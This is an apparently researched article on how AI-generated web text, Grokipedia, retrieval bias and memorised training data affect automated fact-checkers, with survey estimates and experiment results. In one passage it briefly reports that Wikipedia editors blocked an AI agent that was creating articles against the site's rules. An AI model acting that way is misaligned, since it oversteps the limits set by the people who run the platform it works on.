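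Even if all the evidence were dated correctly, that wouldn't remove what a model learned in training. Schlichtkrull and colleagues put AVeriTeC's newest claims in the test set so that they would be newer than models' training data. The newest claim dates from December 2021, so this no longer works for current models. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes the same weakness in a benchmark for claims with images, where only 22 test claims are more recent than the January 2025 training cutoff of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

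To test the effect of memory, Lu and Setiawan had Qwen3-14B check 2,554 claims without evidence, first as written and then with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. The share of true claims it labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. Its overall accuracy dropped by only three points, because most of the claims were false and it correctly labelled more of those as false.

Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the fall to memorised outcomes. But replacing the names also removes information that any checker would need, since nobody can verify that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine. They used GPT-2 XL, whose training text ends in 2017, as a control, and its recognition of true claims didn't fall. This comparison is weak because GPT-2 XL was less accurate than a program that always answered "refuted".

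### A fixed copy or a live search

A fixed copy of Wikipedia keeps a test repeatable, but newer models may lose marks for stating more recent facts. Suppose that model A's training data ends in May 2026 and model B's ends in August. Each makes 100 claims, including five about facts that changed between those dates. A gives the old answers to those five and B gives the new ones. Of the other 95 claims, each model has 90 that are supported. A scores 95% and B scores 90% when checked against a May copy of Wikipedia, and the scores are reversed when the source is up to date.

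FActScore's standard copy of Wikipedia is from April 2023, so if a new model correctly reports that someone died in 2025, FActScore would mark the claim as unsupported. Researchers could use a newer copy, but then they would have to retest all the older models to keep the scores comparable.

Live search avoids this problem but makes it hard to compare results from different years. Fang and Mackenzie tested FactSearch on 50 questions and answers from an earlier checker, FacTool. With GPT-4 as the judge, FactSearch had an F1 score of 94.4 on individual claims, compared with 89.1 for FacTool. They credit the improvement in recall partly to combining several search engines. But they took FacTool's results from its 2023 paper, so the two programs searched the web in different years. Some of the pages that helped FactSearch may not have existed when FacTool ran.

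A compromise is to save web pages from different periods and search the collection that matches each claim's date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* suggests this for forecasting, and HoH's search engine does something similar on a small scale by keeping old versions of articles. Copyright makes this harder on the open web. Lu and Setiawan plan to release the addresses and dates of their evidence pages but not the pages themselves, which include paywalled and social media material. Anyone repeating their study will need those pages to still be online or archived.

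Fang and Mackenzie don't report running FactSearch on the same answers at different times, so it's unclear how much its results change over time. To measure this, researchers could run a live checker on the same texts every month and save the pages it retrieves. They would also need to run it several times on one month's saved pages, because a language model can give different verdicts on identical evidence. Any variation between months beyond what those repeated runs show would then come from changes in the search results.

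## Surveys of AI-generated text on the web and in Wikipedia

Live web searches now return a growing amount of AI-generated text. Estimates of its share in surveys published in 2026 range from a tenth of web pages to about half of new articles, mostly because the surveys count different things. The broadest survey, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that 23.6% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited (95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%).

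The sample contains 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies much of the public web. The snapshots run from January 2019 to August 2026, and every sampled page has at least 500 characters of main text. The share of pages with AI text rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

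### From flagged pages to an estimate

Surveys like this one use detectors, which are programs that look for patterns more typical of language models than of people. A detector makes the same two kinds of error as a fact-checker, so the share of pages it flags needs the same correction, t = (m − e)/(c − e). Here t is the share of pages that contain AI text, m is the share flagged, c is the chance that the detector flags a page with AI text, and e is the chance that it flags a page without any.

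To measure e, Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector, Open Pangram, on snapshots from before 2022, when language models produced very little of the text on the web, and counted every flag as a false alarm. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language, possibly because it reacted to website templates. As a check, they ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

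Visokay and colleagues measured c on collections of text whose origin was known, because the old pages contain almost no AI text. They left out one collection because Open Pangram had been trained on part of it. Including it would have made the detector seem better at catching AI text, which would have lowered the final estimate by about a fifth. In the other collections, Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of English texts that a model had written or helped to write.

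That range makes a big difference to the estimate. Suppose Open Pangram flags 25% of a group of English pages and e is 0.045. The formula then gives a true share of 33% if c is 0.66, but 21% if c is 1.

A second detector, Binoculars, also scored the pages with English text. It measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. If t is the share of pages with AI text, the probability that both detectors flag a page is

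t × c₁c₂ + (1 − t) × e₁e₂,

where the subscripts refer to the two detectors. Similar expressions give the probability that only one flags it, or neither. A statistical model then finds the values of t, c and e that best explain how often each combination occurs. It does this for groups of pages with the same language, length, type of web address and number of incoming links, and weights each group by its size on the web.

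The expression above assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently. This held for the old English pages, where both detectors flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million pages, compared with 5,422 expected by chance. But they tended to miss the same AI texts. Visokay and colleagues expect this to have only a limited effect on the estimate.

### How firm is the 24%?

The least certain step is applying error rates from old pages and test collections to recent web pages. Visokay and colleagues let the error rates change once, after 2021. Without that change, the estimate is 27.7%, but the model fits the data much worse. Changing other assumptions gives estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%.

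In a smaller trial that let the false-alarm rate keep changing, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much the rate could change. The data couldn't distinguish this version from one with a single change, because more flags can mean either more AI text or more false alarms. The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore understates the real uncertainty.

Binoculars caught between 34% and 73% of AI texts in the test collections, but it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots. If Binoculars also caught at least 34% of AI texts on the web, no more than about a third of Open Pangram's flags on those pages would be right. Visokay and colleagues conclude instead that Binoculars is almost uninformative on web pages.

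Their explanation is more plausible than a sudden surge in false alarms. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the Pew Research Center, reports that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of English pages before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 10% in July 2026. People may have picked up some phrases that chatbots often use, but probably not enough to cause that increase. Still, the 24% depends almost entirely on one detector.

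### Sites that few others link to

Visokay and colleagues also ranked websites by PageRank, a measure that gives a site a high score if many other high-scoring sites link to it. The top tier contains about 900 sites, including those of the Internet Archive, Wikimedia and the European Union. An estimated 11.6% of pages in this tier contain AI text. The share rises with each lower tier and reaches 27.5% in the lowest, which contains 90% of all sites.

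This gradient is more certain than the overall level. It appeared in every version of the model that let the error rates change and the amount of AI text grow. Differences in language, page length and type of web address explain little of it. Adjusting for all three still gives 11.1% for the top tier and 26.7% for the lowest. Uncorrected flags would have made the gap look smaller, because Open Pangram raised more false alarms on English pages in the top tier.

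The gradient matters for long-tail entities because evidence about them may come mostly from sites with few incoming links. A checker looking for Ilse Varnholt's medal is more likely to find it on a small botanical society's site than on one of the 900 top sites. That would expose it to more AI text than a checker looking up a famous scientist. This is only an inference, since Visokay and colleagues didn't sort pages by subject. Their lower tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. AI-generated marketing text on such sites raises the tier's share of AI text without affecting what a checker finds about a botanist. Researchers could test the inference by searching for claims about famous and obscure subjects and running a detector on the results.

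The share of AI text among all pages can also differ from its share of search results. Someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of the time on top-tier sites and so see less AI text than the overall figure suggests. A search engine might show more or less than that, depending on how it ranks AI-written pages.

The estimates also vary by type of site, at 29.5% for .com addresses, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. The "curated web" in the LLMpedia study automatically accepts the last three, so it would contain less AI text than the open web.

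None of these figures measures accuracy. If the botanical society used a chatbot to tidy up its list of medal winners, the page would count as AI-edited even if every name on it were correct.

### Why other surveys give different numbers

Some surveys count everything now on the web, while others count only recent material, which contains more AI text. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) counts only recent material, using 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl dated between January 2020 and March 2026. According to Visokay and colleagues, Graphite found that nearly half of new articles were primarily AI-generated, and that this share stayed about the same from early 2025 to early 2026.

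This plateau and the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found can both be right. The AI-generated share of new articles was still climbing from a low level in 2023 and 2024, so each year's articles added less AI text to the web than later years' articles did.

News articles contain less AI text. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* describes a University of Maryland study by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers. A Pangram detector found AI text in just over 9% of the articles. Visokay and colleagues add that most of it was in small local papers, which may be the only source for many local facts.

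| Survey | What it counts | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, to early 2026 | Nearly half, counting only primarily AI-generated articles |
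| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | About 9% |

The two figures from Bestvater and colleagues differ because the 10% includes pages published before ChatGPT was released. The 35% is less representative because it relies on pages that state a publication date, and only 10–15% of pages do.

The gap between 10% and 32.8% is harder to explain, because both figures describe English pages of all ages and rely mainly on the same detector. Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for the detector's errors, but with e at 0.01 and c at 0.73, the correction would raise their 10% only to about 13%.

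Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of pages. Visokay and colleagues excluded about 42% of Common Crawl's pages, mostly because they had too little text, and removed menus from the rest. They calculate that the detector would flag 13–19% of English pages without these steps. They write that this range "brackets" the Pew figure, but the Pew figure of 10% is below the range. The two teams also used different methods to set the score at which a page is flagged, which might account for the rest of the gap.

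Pew Research Center notes that its 35% figure matches an earlier finding by Dolezal and colleagues, who detected AI text in 35% of newly published websites. Both surveys used detectors from Pangram, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same is true of Pew's comparison of Open Pangram with a commercial Pangram model. The two models gave the same result for 96% of pages, and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

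These surveys largely miss social media, since Common Crawl can't reach many of the major platforms. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, studied 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and found little AI text overall, but as much as 9% in some communities in some months. They counted only longer posts that their detector rated as almost certainly machine-written, so the real share was probably higher.

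### AI text in new Wikipedia articles

The available counts of AI-generated text in Wikipedia cover new articles, which are a small part of the encyclopedia. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), is an early example. According to its abstract, as posted by The Living Library, detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles when set to flag 1% of older ones. The shares were lower in German, French and Italian. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many were self-promotional or one-sided.

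More recent figures come from Ellia Lebleu, a founding member of WikiProject AI Cleanup, whose volunteers look for AI-generated material on Wikipedia. She told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that Pangram flagged about 20% of new English articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*. She called these figures a "very conservative lower bound" and said that Pangram had raised no false alarms on Wikipedia text from before ChatGPT.

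The figures include drafts, which other editors may reject, so the share among published articles is probably lower. For the same reason, and because the detectors differ, the numbers don't show that AI text quadrupled after 2024. Lebleu suggests that the decline in 2026 may have occurred because new rules discouraged people from submitting AI text, or because text from newer models is harder to detect.

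Researchers who use an old copy of Wikipedia avoid most AI-generated text. FActScore uses a copy from four months after ChatGPT's release, so chatbot text had little time to accumulate. A newer copy would contain fewer outdated facts but more AI-generated text.

The effect on fact-checking depends on whether the AI text is accurate. In January 2026, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reported on 3,078 articles created through the organisation's training programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%), and staff spent a month checking those by hand. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that they contained a plausible sentence that cited a real source, but the source didn't contain the information. Lebleu also describes such citations as "extremely commonplace", whereas invented sources have become much rarer.

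A checker that uses the article as evidence would mark such a sentence as supported even if it is false. The staff reviewed only the flagged articles, so their result doesn't show how much worse they were than unflagged ones.

Wiki Education still runs its participants' edits through the detector. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), it says it treats a flag as a reason to look more closely at the text, not as proof that a chatbot wrote it.

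### Wikipedia's rule against AI-written articles

In November 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles "from scratch" (Willison, 2025). Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) reports that a stricter rule replaced it in March 2026. Editors can no longer use language models to generate or rewrite articles, but they can still use them for copy-editing and translation.

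These exceptions make it harder to enforce the rule with a detector. In one of the test collections that Visokay and colleagues used, the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which a model had written less than a quarter of the text. A flag therefore can't show whether someone asked a chatbot to write a whole article or only to correct the grammar.

Editors also look at behaviour. Lebleu gives the example of someone who creates five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors blocked an AI agent that had written articles on subjects including Constitutional AI. The amount of material is also a problem. One reviewer quoted in *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects* complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

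To help with this work, one editor has built an AI program that checks whether an article's sources support its claims. Lebleu warns that it won't always be right. If editors rely on it, its mistakes could leave errors in articles that other automated fact-checkers later use as evidence.

The rule can't protect a checker that searches the whole web, where it may also find AI-written encyclopedias such as Grokipedia.

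### Other language editions

The March rule applies only to English Wikipedia. Some other editions have relied on automated writing since long before ChatGPT. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reports that programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. One user generated over a million articles of disputed quality for the Egyptian Arabic edition.

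Much automatically generated text comes from simple programs that turn structured data into articles, so it doesn't count as AI-generated here. Wikipedia's first such program made articles from US census results. These articles increase coverage, but they repeat any errors in the data.

Machine translation can also carry errors from one edition to another. If an editor translates the English article on Varnholt into Danish with a language model, the Danish version will also give 1948 as the year she joined Aarhus University. A checker that searches both editions would find two articles that agree on the wrong year. The surveys of AI text don't count translations separately, so they can't show how common this is in smaller editions.

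Detectors are also less reliable in languages other than English. In a test covering eight such languages, Open Pangram caught only 36% of the AI texts, while Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same texts. The test didn't include Danish. More than half of the non-English pages that Visokay and colleagues sampled were in languages missing from all their test collections. They estimate that 17.0% of pages without any English contain AI text, but other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 13.3% to 18.4%.

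## What happens when checkers retrieve machine-written evidence

An accurate machine-written page can still be poor evidence for a claim, because its content may come from the claim itself or from the claim's source. Such circular evidence can reach a fact-checker in three ways.

A chatbot's false claim can become evidence when another website republishes it. Suppose a chatbot invents a medal for the botanist Ilse Varnholt, and a gardening website copies the answer onto a page about Danish botanists. The next checker that searches for the medal finds this page and returns "supported".

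Shared training text can also lead a machine-written page to confirm a false claim. If an encyclopedia wrongly says that Varnholt joined Aarhus University in 1948, two models trained on it can repeat the mistake without either copying the other. If one writes a web page and the other writes the biography, the page will confirm the mistake in the biography.

The last is the checker's own memory. The language model that gives the verdict may also have learned the year 1948 in training, and it may mark that year as correct whatever the search returns.

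Republication, shared training text and verdicts from memory all make false claims more likely to pass, which raises e in the score formula. The first two at least leave a page that a reader can inspect, but a verdict from memory may cite a page that had no influence on it.

### Filling the search results with machine-written pages

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested what happens as machine-written pages accumulate. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a dataset for testing search programs, and saved ten pages from Google for each question. They then had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, write 20 new articles per question, each combining a random selection of the ten original pages, as a website might do to attract search traffic cheaply.

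The researchers added these pages one at a time until they made up two thirds of the pool. They compared two ways of ranking the pages: BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by the words it shares with the query, and GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano then answered the questions from the ten highest-ranked pages, and a larger model, GPT-5 mini, checked its answers against the known ones.

| Machine-written pages added per question | Number in the top ten if ranked at random | Number in BM25's top ten | Number in GPT-5 nano's top ten | Correct answers with BM25 | Correct answers with GPT-5 nano's ranking |
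|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 67.7% | 70.2% |

By the last round, machine-written pages filled about eight of the top ten places, mostly because there were so many of them. Random ranking would have given them between six and seven. The rankers' bias toward these pages was clearer earlier, when there were only five per question and more than four of them reached the top ten on average. Yu and colleagues write that GPT-5 nano's bias stayed stronger than BM25's, but in the last round it was slightly weaker.

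Accuracy hardly changed, even though over 80% of the pages cited in the final answers were machine-written. With only 1,000 questions, the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

In another condition, the added pages were deliberately misleading. In the last round, BM25 put about two of them in the top ten and GPT-5 nano almost none, and the answers hardly ever cited them. Accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the misleading pages. But accuracy with GPT-5 nano's ranking also fell, to 66.6%, in a round when misleading pages took only about two of its 10,000 top-ten places, so a drop of two or three points can have other causes.

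### What stable accuracy can hide

Yu and colleagues call the results with the ordinary machine-written pages "deceptively healthy". The answers stayed as accurate as before, but the pages behind them were no longer separate sources. All 20 machine-written pages for a question came from the same ten originals, and only about two of those originals were still in the top ten. A checker that requires two supporting pages could easily find two that repeat the same original, and it would be less likely to see an original that disagreed.

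The accuracy figures are still somewhat reassuring. GPT-5 mini judged 67% of the machine-written pages correct, compared with 52% of the originals. An article that combines several pages has more chances to include the right answer, which probably explains the difference. Someone who only wants an answer to a common question may find such a page more useful than any of its sources.

This benefit depends on good originals. MS MARCO's questions have established answers, and Google found ten pages for each. If the only page about Varnholt gives the year as 1948, 20 articles based on it will all give 1948. The experiment measured how often a model answered questions correctly, not how often a checker accepted false claims. A checker could answer the questions equally well while e rose for claims that one of the originals got wrong.

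Another limitation is that every step used models from the same family. GPT-5 nano wrote the pages, ranked them and answered the questions, so its ranking may partly reflect a bias toward its own style. GPT-5 mini judged the answers by comparing them with known answers, so bias is less likely at that step. Repeating the experiment with pages written by another company's model would show how much the ranking depends on a shared style.

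### Do search programs prefer machine-written text?

BM25 only counts words, so it probably ranked the machine-written pages higher because Yu and colleagues had instructed GPT-5 nano to include distinctive words from the originals. Many newer systems instead use neural retrievers, which represent each text as a list of numbers and look for texts with similar meanings.

Dai and colleagues reported in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024) that neural retrievers tend to rank a language model's version of a passage above a human version with the same meaning. *Spiral of Silence* (2024) studied the effects of machine-written text feeding back into the sources that question-answering systems search.

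Later work suggests that this preference for machine-written text isn't built into neural retrievers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced Dai and colleagues' result with four retrievers but noticed that all four had trained on MS MARCO. They then tested one of the four, Contriever, before and after that training. One test used SciFact, a set of scientific claims with the research abstracts that support or refute them. Before the MS MARCO training, Contriever ranked the human-written version of the right abstract first for 27.7% of claims and the machine-written version first for 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

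Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern more widely. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that contained both human and machine-written versions of the passages. Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on examples that people had marked as relevant to a query. The results for those five favoured the machine-written versions in all 14 collections, while the results for the other eight were mixed.

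The machine-written passages' share of the top five places, with higher places given more weight, ranged from 50.5% to 60% on FEVER's claims and from 54% to 66% on a set of claims about the climate. With no preference, their share would have been about half.

The reason for the preference is less clear. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that retrievers overrate predictable text, which language models tend to write. Xion and Nejdl tested this by measuring how predictable each passage was to the retriever itself, and found that predictability matched relevance hardly better than chance. Huang and colleagues found that passages people had marked as relevant were more predictable than the rest, so a retriever could learn to treat predictability as a sign of relevance. But the correlation between predictability and a passage's score had a magnitude of at most 0.033, which would account for about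 a thousandth of the variation in scores. Predictability is probably one of several surface features that retrievers learn from their training examples.

These experiments used retrievers that researchers can download. Commercial search engines don't publish their full ranking methods, so the results can't show whether Google or Bing has the same preference. The experiments also compared passages with the same meaning, so they measured a preference for a style of writing, not for false statements.

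### Evidence written from the claim

In Yu and colleagues' main condition, GPT-5 nano had real web pages to work from, but in republication the claim comes from a model that may have had no source at all. Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025) came closer to this situation in *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection*. They studied programs that use web evidence to decide whether a news photograph belongs with its caption.

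The researchers gave GPT-4 only the caption and asked it for a short text about the main subject, or for evidence that supported or refuted the caption. Some of the texts were wrong, including one that described the British television channel BBC3 as focusing on political debates. In the larger test set, the 67,016 machine-written texts slightly outnumbered the 60,848 texts from the web. Adding the machine-written texts and machine-made images lowered the performance of leading programs by more than nine percentage points.

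These results may differ from Yu and colleagues' stable accuracy because the models had different source material. An article based on ten real pages can preserve their accurate information, whereas a text based only on a caption can add nothing reliable beyond what the model learned in training. However, the two studies used different tasks, and the added images may account for some of the nine points. Some of GPT-4's texts also argued against the caption, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using a claim as evidence for itself.

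Yan and colleagues report that the programs did better when they prioritized the texts that best matched the photograph and the images that best matched the caption. This makes sense because the photograph didn't come from the caption, so the program can compare evidence against each separately. A checker that receives only a sentence about Varnholt has no second item to compare against.

### Taking the evidence away

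Researchers can test a checker's reliance on memory by removing the evidence it cites. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a model received a claim and a set of numbered sentences, and returned a verdict with the sentences that justified it. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. They used only claims that the evidence supported or refuted. A checker that relied entirely on the evidence would change its verdict to "insufficient" once no relevant sentences were left.

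The table shows the share of FEVER claims for which each model returned the original correct verdict. The last two columns are derived from the paper's sensitivity scores.

| Model | All evidence present | After one removal | After four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 47% | 27% |
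| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training on FEVER | 96.2% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with evidence removed | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Three of the four off-the-shelf models lost more than half of their correct verdicts after a single removal, and two had almost none left after four removals. Deng and colleagues' conclusion that these models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence is therefore too strong.

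Some of the verdicts that survived the first removal were probably still supported by good evidence. In the first round, the four models cited only 65% to 70% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. Deng and colleagues also note that FEVER's annotators didn't mark every relevant sentence. A model could therefore lose one supporting sentence and find another. This is less likely after four removals, so the 19% for GPT-4o mini and 27% for Llama are better evidence that the models relied on memory.

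FEVER may also make memory look more important than it usually is, because its claims come from popular Wikipedia pages. On three other sets of claims, GPT-4o mini kept less than 4% of its original accuracy after four removals. Models have probably memorized little about someone as obscure as Varnholt, so a republished claim is likely the bigger danger for her.

The version of Llama with ordinary training had the highest accuracy in the table when all the evidence was present, but its verdicts barely changed when the sentences it cited were removed. It had trained only on claims with enough evidence for a verdict, so it had never learned when to answer "insufficient". It may have based those verdicts on memorized facts, the wording of the claims or the remaining evidence. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen this version.

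Deng and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on each claim twice, once with the evidence, where the right output is the verdict, and once without it, where the right output is "insufficient". The resulting model did almost perfectly on FEVER, which is unsurprising because the training closely resembles the test. It also kept no more than 8% of its accuracy after one removal of evidence on the three other sets, which it hadn't seen in training. With all the evidence present, it was less accurate on climate claims, giving 74.9% correct verdicts compared with 84.5% for the model with ordinary training, whose lead may come partly from memory.

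The study counts only correct verdicts that persist, so it can't show how often a model has memorized something false. It also removes evidence without replacing it with contrary evidence. The worst case for a fact-checker is a model that has memorized 1948, is given a page that gives 1938, and still accepts 1948. Schuster and colleagues came closer to this case by altering FEVER evidence, though their models were far smaller than current ones.

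### Looking for shared mistakes

None of these experiments measures how often the model that writes a claim and the model that checks it make the same mistake. In the EAVer study, the small untrained model passed most unsupported claims when it couldn't search. It may have shared some mistakes with the models that wrote the claims, or it may have accepted anything that sounded plausible.

To separate these explanations, researchers could collect false claims that chatbots have made, using independent records to confirm that they are false. They could also alter true claims about the same people to create equally plausible falsehoods. If a second model, working without evidence, accepted more of the chatbots' false claims than the altered claims, the difference would be an estimate of how many mistakes the models share. Repeating the test with evidence that gives the right answer would show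 how many of those mistakes remain in the final verdicts.

Shared training text can also put the same mistake on a web page. The LLMpedia project offers a way to study this, since three companies' models wrote about the same 1,000 subjects. Comparing the claims that Wikipedia contradicts would show how often two models wrote the same falsehood. Researchers would need another source to find mistakes that Wikipedia also contains.

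### When Wikipedia cites its own copy

Circular evidence is older than chatbots. Eric Randall described a well-known case in his 2014 New Yorker article *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark*. In 2008, a student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. The name then appeared in British newspapers and in a book from a university press. Wikipedia's article eventually cited one of those newspapers as its source for the name.

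Wikipedia's rules forbid citing publications that rely on Wikipedia, but neither an editor nor an automated fact-checker can easily tell when a newspaper has relied on it. The fact-checker would find an encyclopedia, several newspapers and a book in agreement. Repeating a wrong date doesn't make it right, though a nickname can become genuine if enough people use it.

### Grokipedia as a source

Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, makes this kind of copying possible on a much larger scale. It launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (February 2026) reported that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was both proposing and approving most of the edits.

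Grokipedia also depends heavily on Wikipedia. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that more than half of its entries largely follow Wikipedia's, some of them word for word. Law's *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (2026), written for the search-marketing company Ahrefs, compared 10,000 pairs of articles and found that the paired articles were very similar in meaning. This is weaker evidence of copying, because independent articles on the same person should also be similar.

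A checker that finds a claim in both encyclopedias may therefore have found the same source twice. Where Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, it often uses worse sources. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, quotes an analysis of articles on controversial subjects, which found that 85.3% of Grokipedia articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% of Wikipedia articles.

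In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), Bill Adair, who created PolitiFact, counts 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, which is labeled "fact-checked by Grok". He attributes only seven to invention. Wikipedia's article about him has 700 words and, he says, no errors. Another Grokipedia article merges him with a baseball player of the same name, describing him as managing the Chicago White Sox in 1970 and later winning a Pulitzer Prize.

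Adair can judge these articles better than an annotator with a search engine because he knows the facts firsthand. But one person's biography isn't enough to estimate the error rate across millions of articles, especially when other people share his name, which made confusion more likely.

Grokipedia has also gone out of date without notice to readers. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 articles with suggested edits and found that Grokipedia had not decided on any suggestion in the previous three months and that 13,002 were still pending. One was to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public, which the company's article still didn't mention in early August.

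DiResta and Robertson also checked for silent changes by comparing archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April, and found that none of the text had changed. They rejected the idea that spam had overwhelmed the system, since 97% of the suggestions were factual corrections and Grok had previously accepted about three quarters of those. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September. A checker that relied on Grokipedia during those five months would have been using an old copy that appeared to be current.

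### How often chatbots cite it

According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, the Guardian found in tests that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, cited Grokipedia on certain subjects. These included the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and the historian Richard Evans, an expert witness in a libel trial brought by a Holocaust denier. The model didn't cite Grokipedia when asked about media bias against Donald Trump. OpenAI replied that the model draws on a wide range of public sources and applies safety filters.

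Cases like these show that a chatbot can use Grokipedia as a source, but not how often it does. The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reports figures that Ahrefs provided in January 2026. Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million test prompts, or about 1.9%. English Wikipedia appeared in nearly 2.9 million, or 21%.

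The same article gives a much lower figure from Profound, another marketing company, which found that Grokipedia received 0.01% to 0.02% of daily ChatGPT citations. A share of citations should be lower than a share of responses, because one response can cite many sources. But if each response cited 14 sources, as GPT-4o's did in Vykopal and colleagues' study, 1.9% of responses would be about 0.14% of citations. That is at least seven times Profound's figure, so the rate probably depends heavily on which questions the companies used.

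Neither figure is a rate for fact-checkers. The News International cites experts who say that chatbots tend to use Grokipedia for niche or highly specific questions, and a checker produces many such questions when it splits a biography into claims. None of these reports traces a false claim from a model to Grokipedia to a checker's verdict.

### Automated verdicts as evidence

Some websites publish the output of automated fact-checkers, and other checkers can retrieve it. *The future of fact checking is lies, I guess*, a blog post by aphyr, describes one such site, Factually. According to the post, the site takes a reader's question, runs up to three searches, and gives the top nine pages to language models that write an article.

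One such article was the second result when aphyr searched for news about a Chicago pastor whom a federal agent had shot with a pepper ball. It concluded that the available materials didn't support the claim. A second Factually article said that no credible reporting in its materials identified such a pastor. But Fox News had reported the shooting, with video, on 8 October 2025, and a Department of Homeland Security official had posted about it.

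Factually's program had apparently searched badly, so its results supported only a verdict of "insufficient". Once the site published this as a fact-check, it looked like evidence against the claim. Another checker that retrieved the article could return "refuted" for something that had happened. This circular evidence lowers c by making a true claim fail, and a checker that gives extra weight to fact-checking sites would be more likely to make this error.

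These two articles cover one event, and aphyr found them by chance. To estimate how often Factually is wrong, someone would need to check a random sample of its verdicts.

### Ways to avoid circular evidence

A search engine with no preference for machine-written text would help only a little. In the last round of Yu and colleagues' experiment, it would still have filled six or seven of the top ten places with machine-written pages, because they made up two thirds of the pool. Four other measures deal more directly with where the evidence comes from:

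| Measure | Republished claims | Mistakes from shared training text | The checker's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by the subject's name only | Helps if many pages mention the subject | No effect | No effect |
| Use web pages saved before 2022 | Helps with claims that models made later | Removes machine-written pages but keeps the original mistake | No effect |
| Trace each page to its source | Helps if the trail survives | Helps if the trail leads to the shared source | No effect |
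| Check original records | Helps | Helps | Helps only if the model follows the record |

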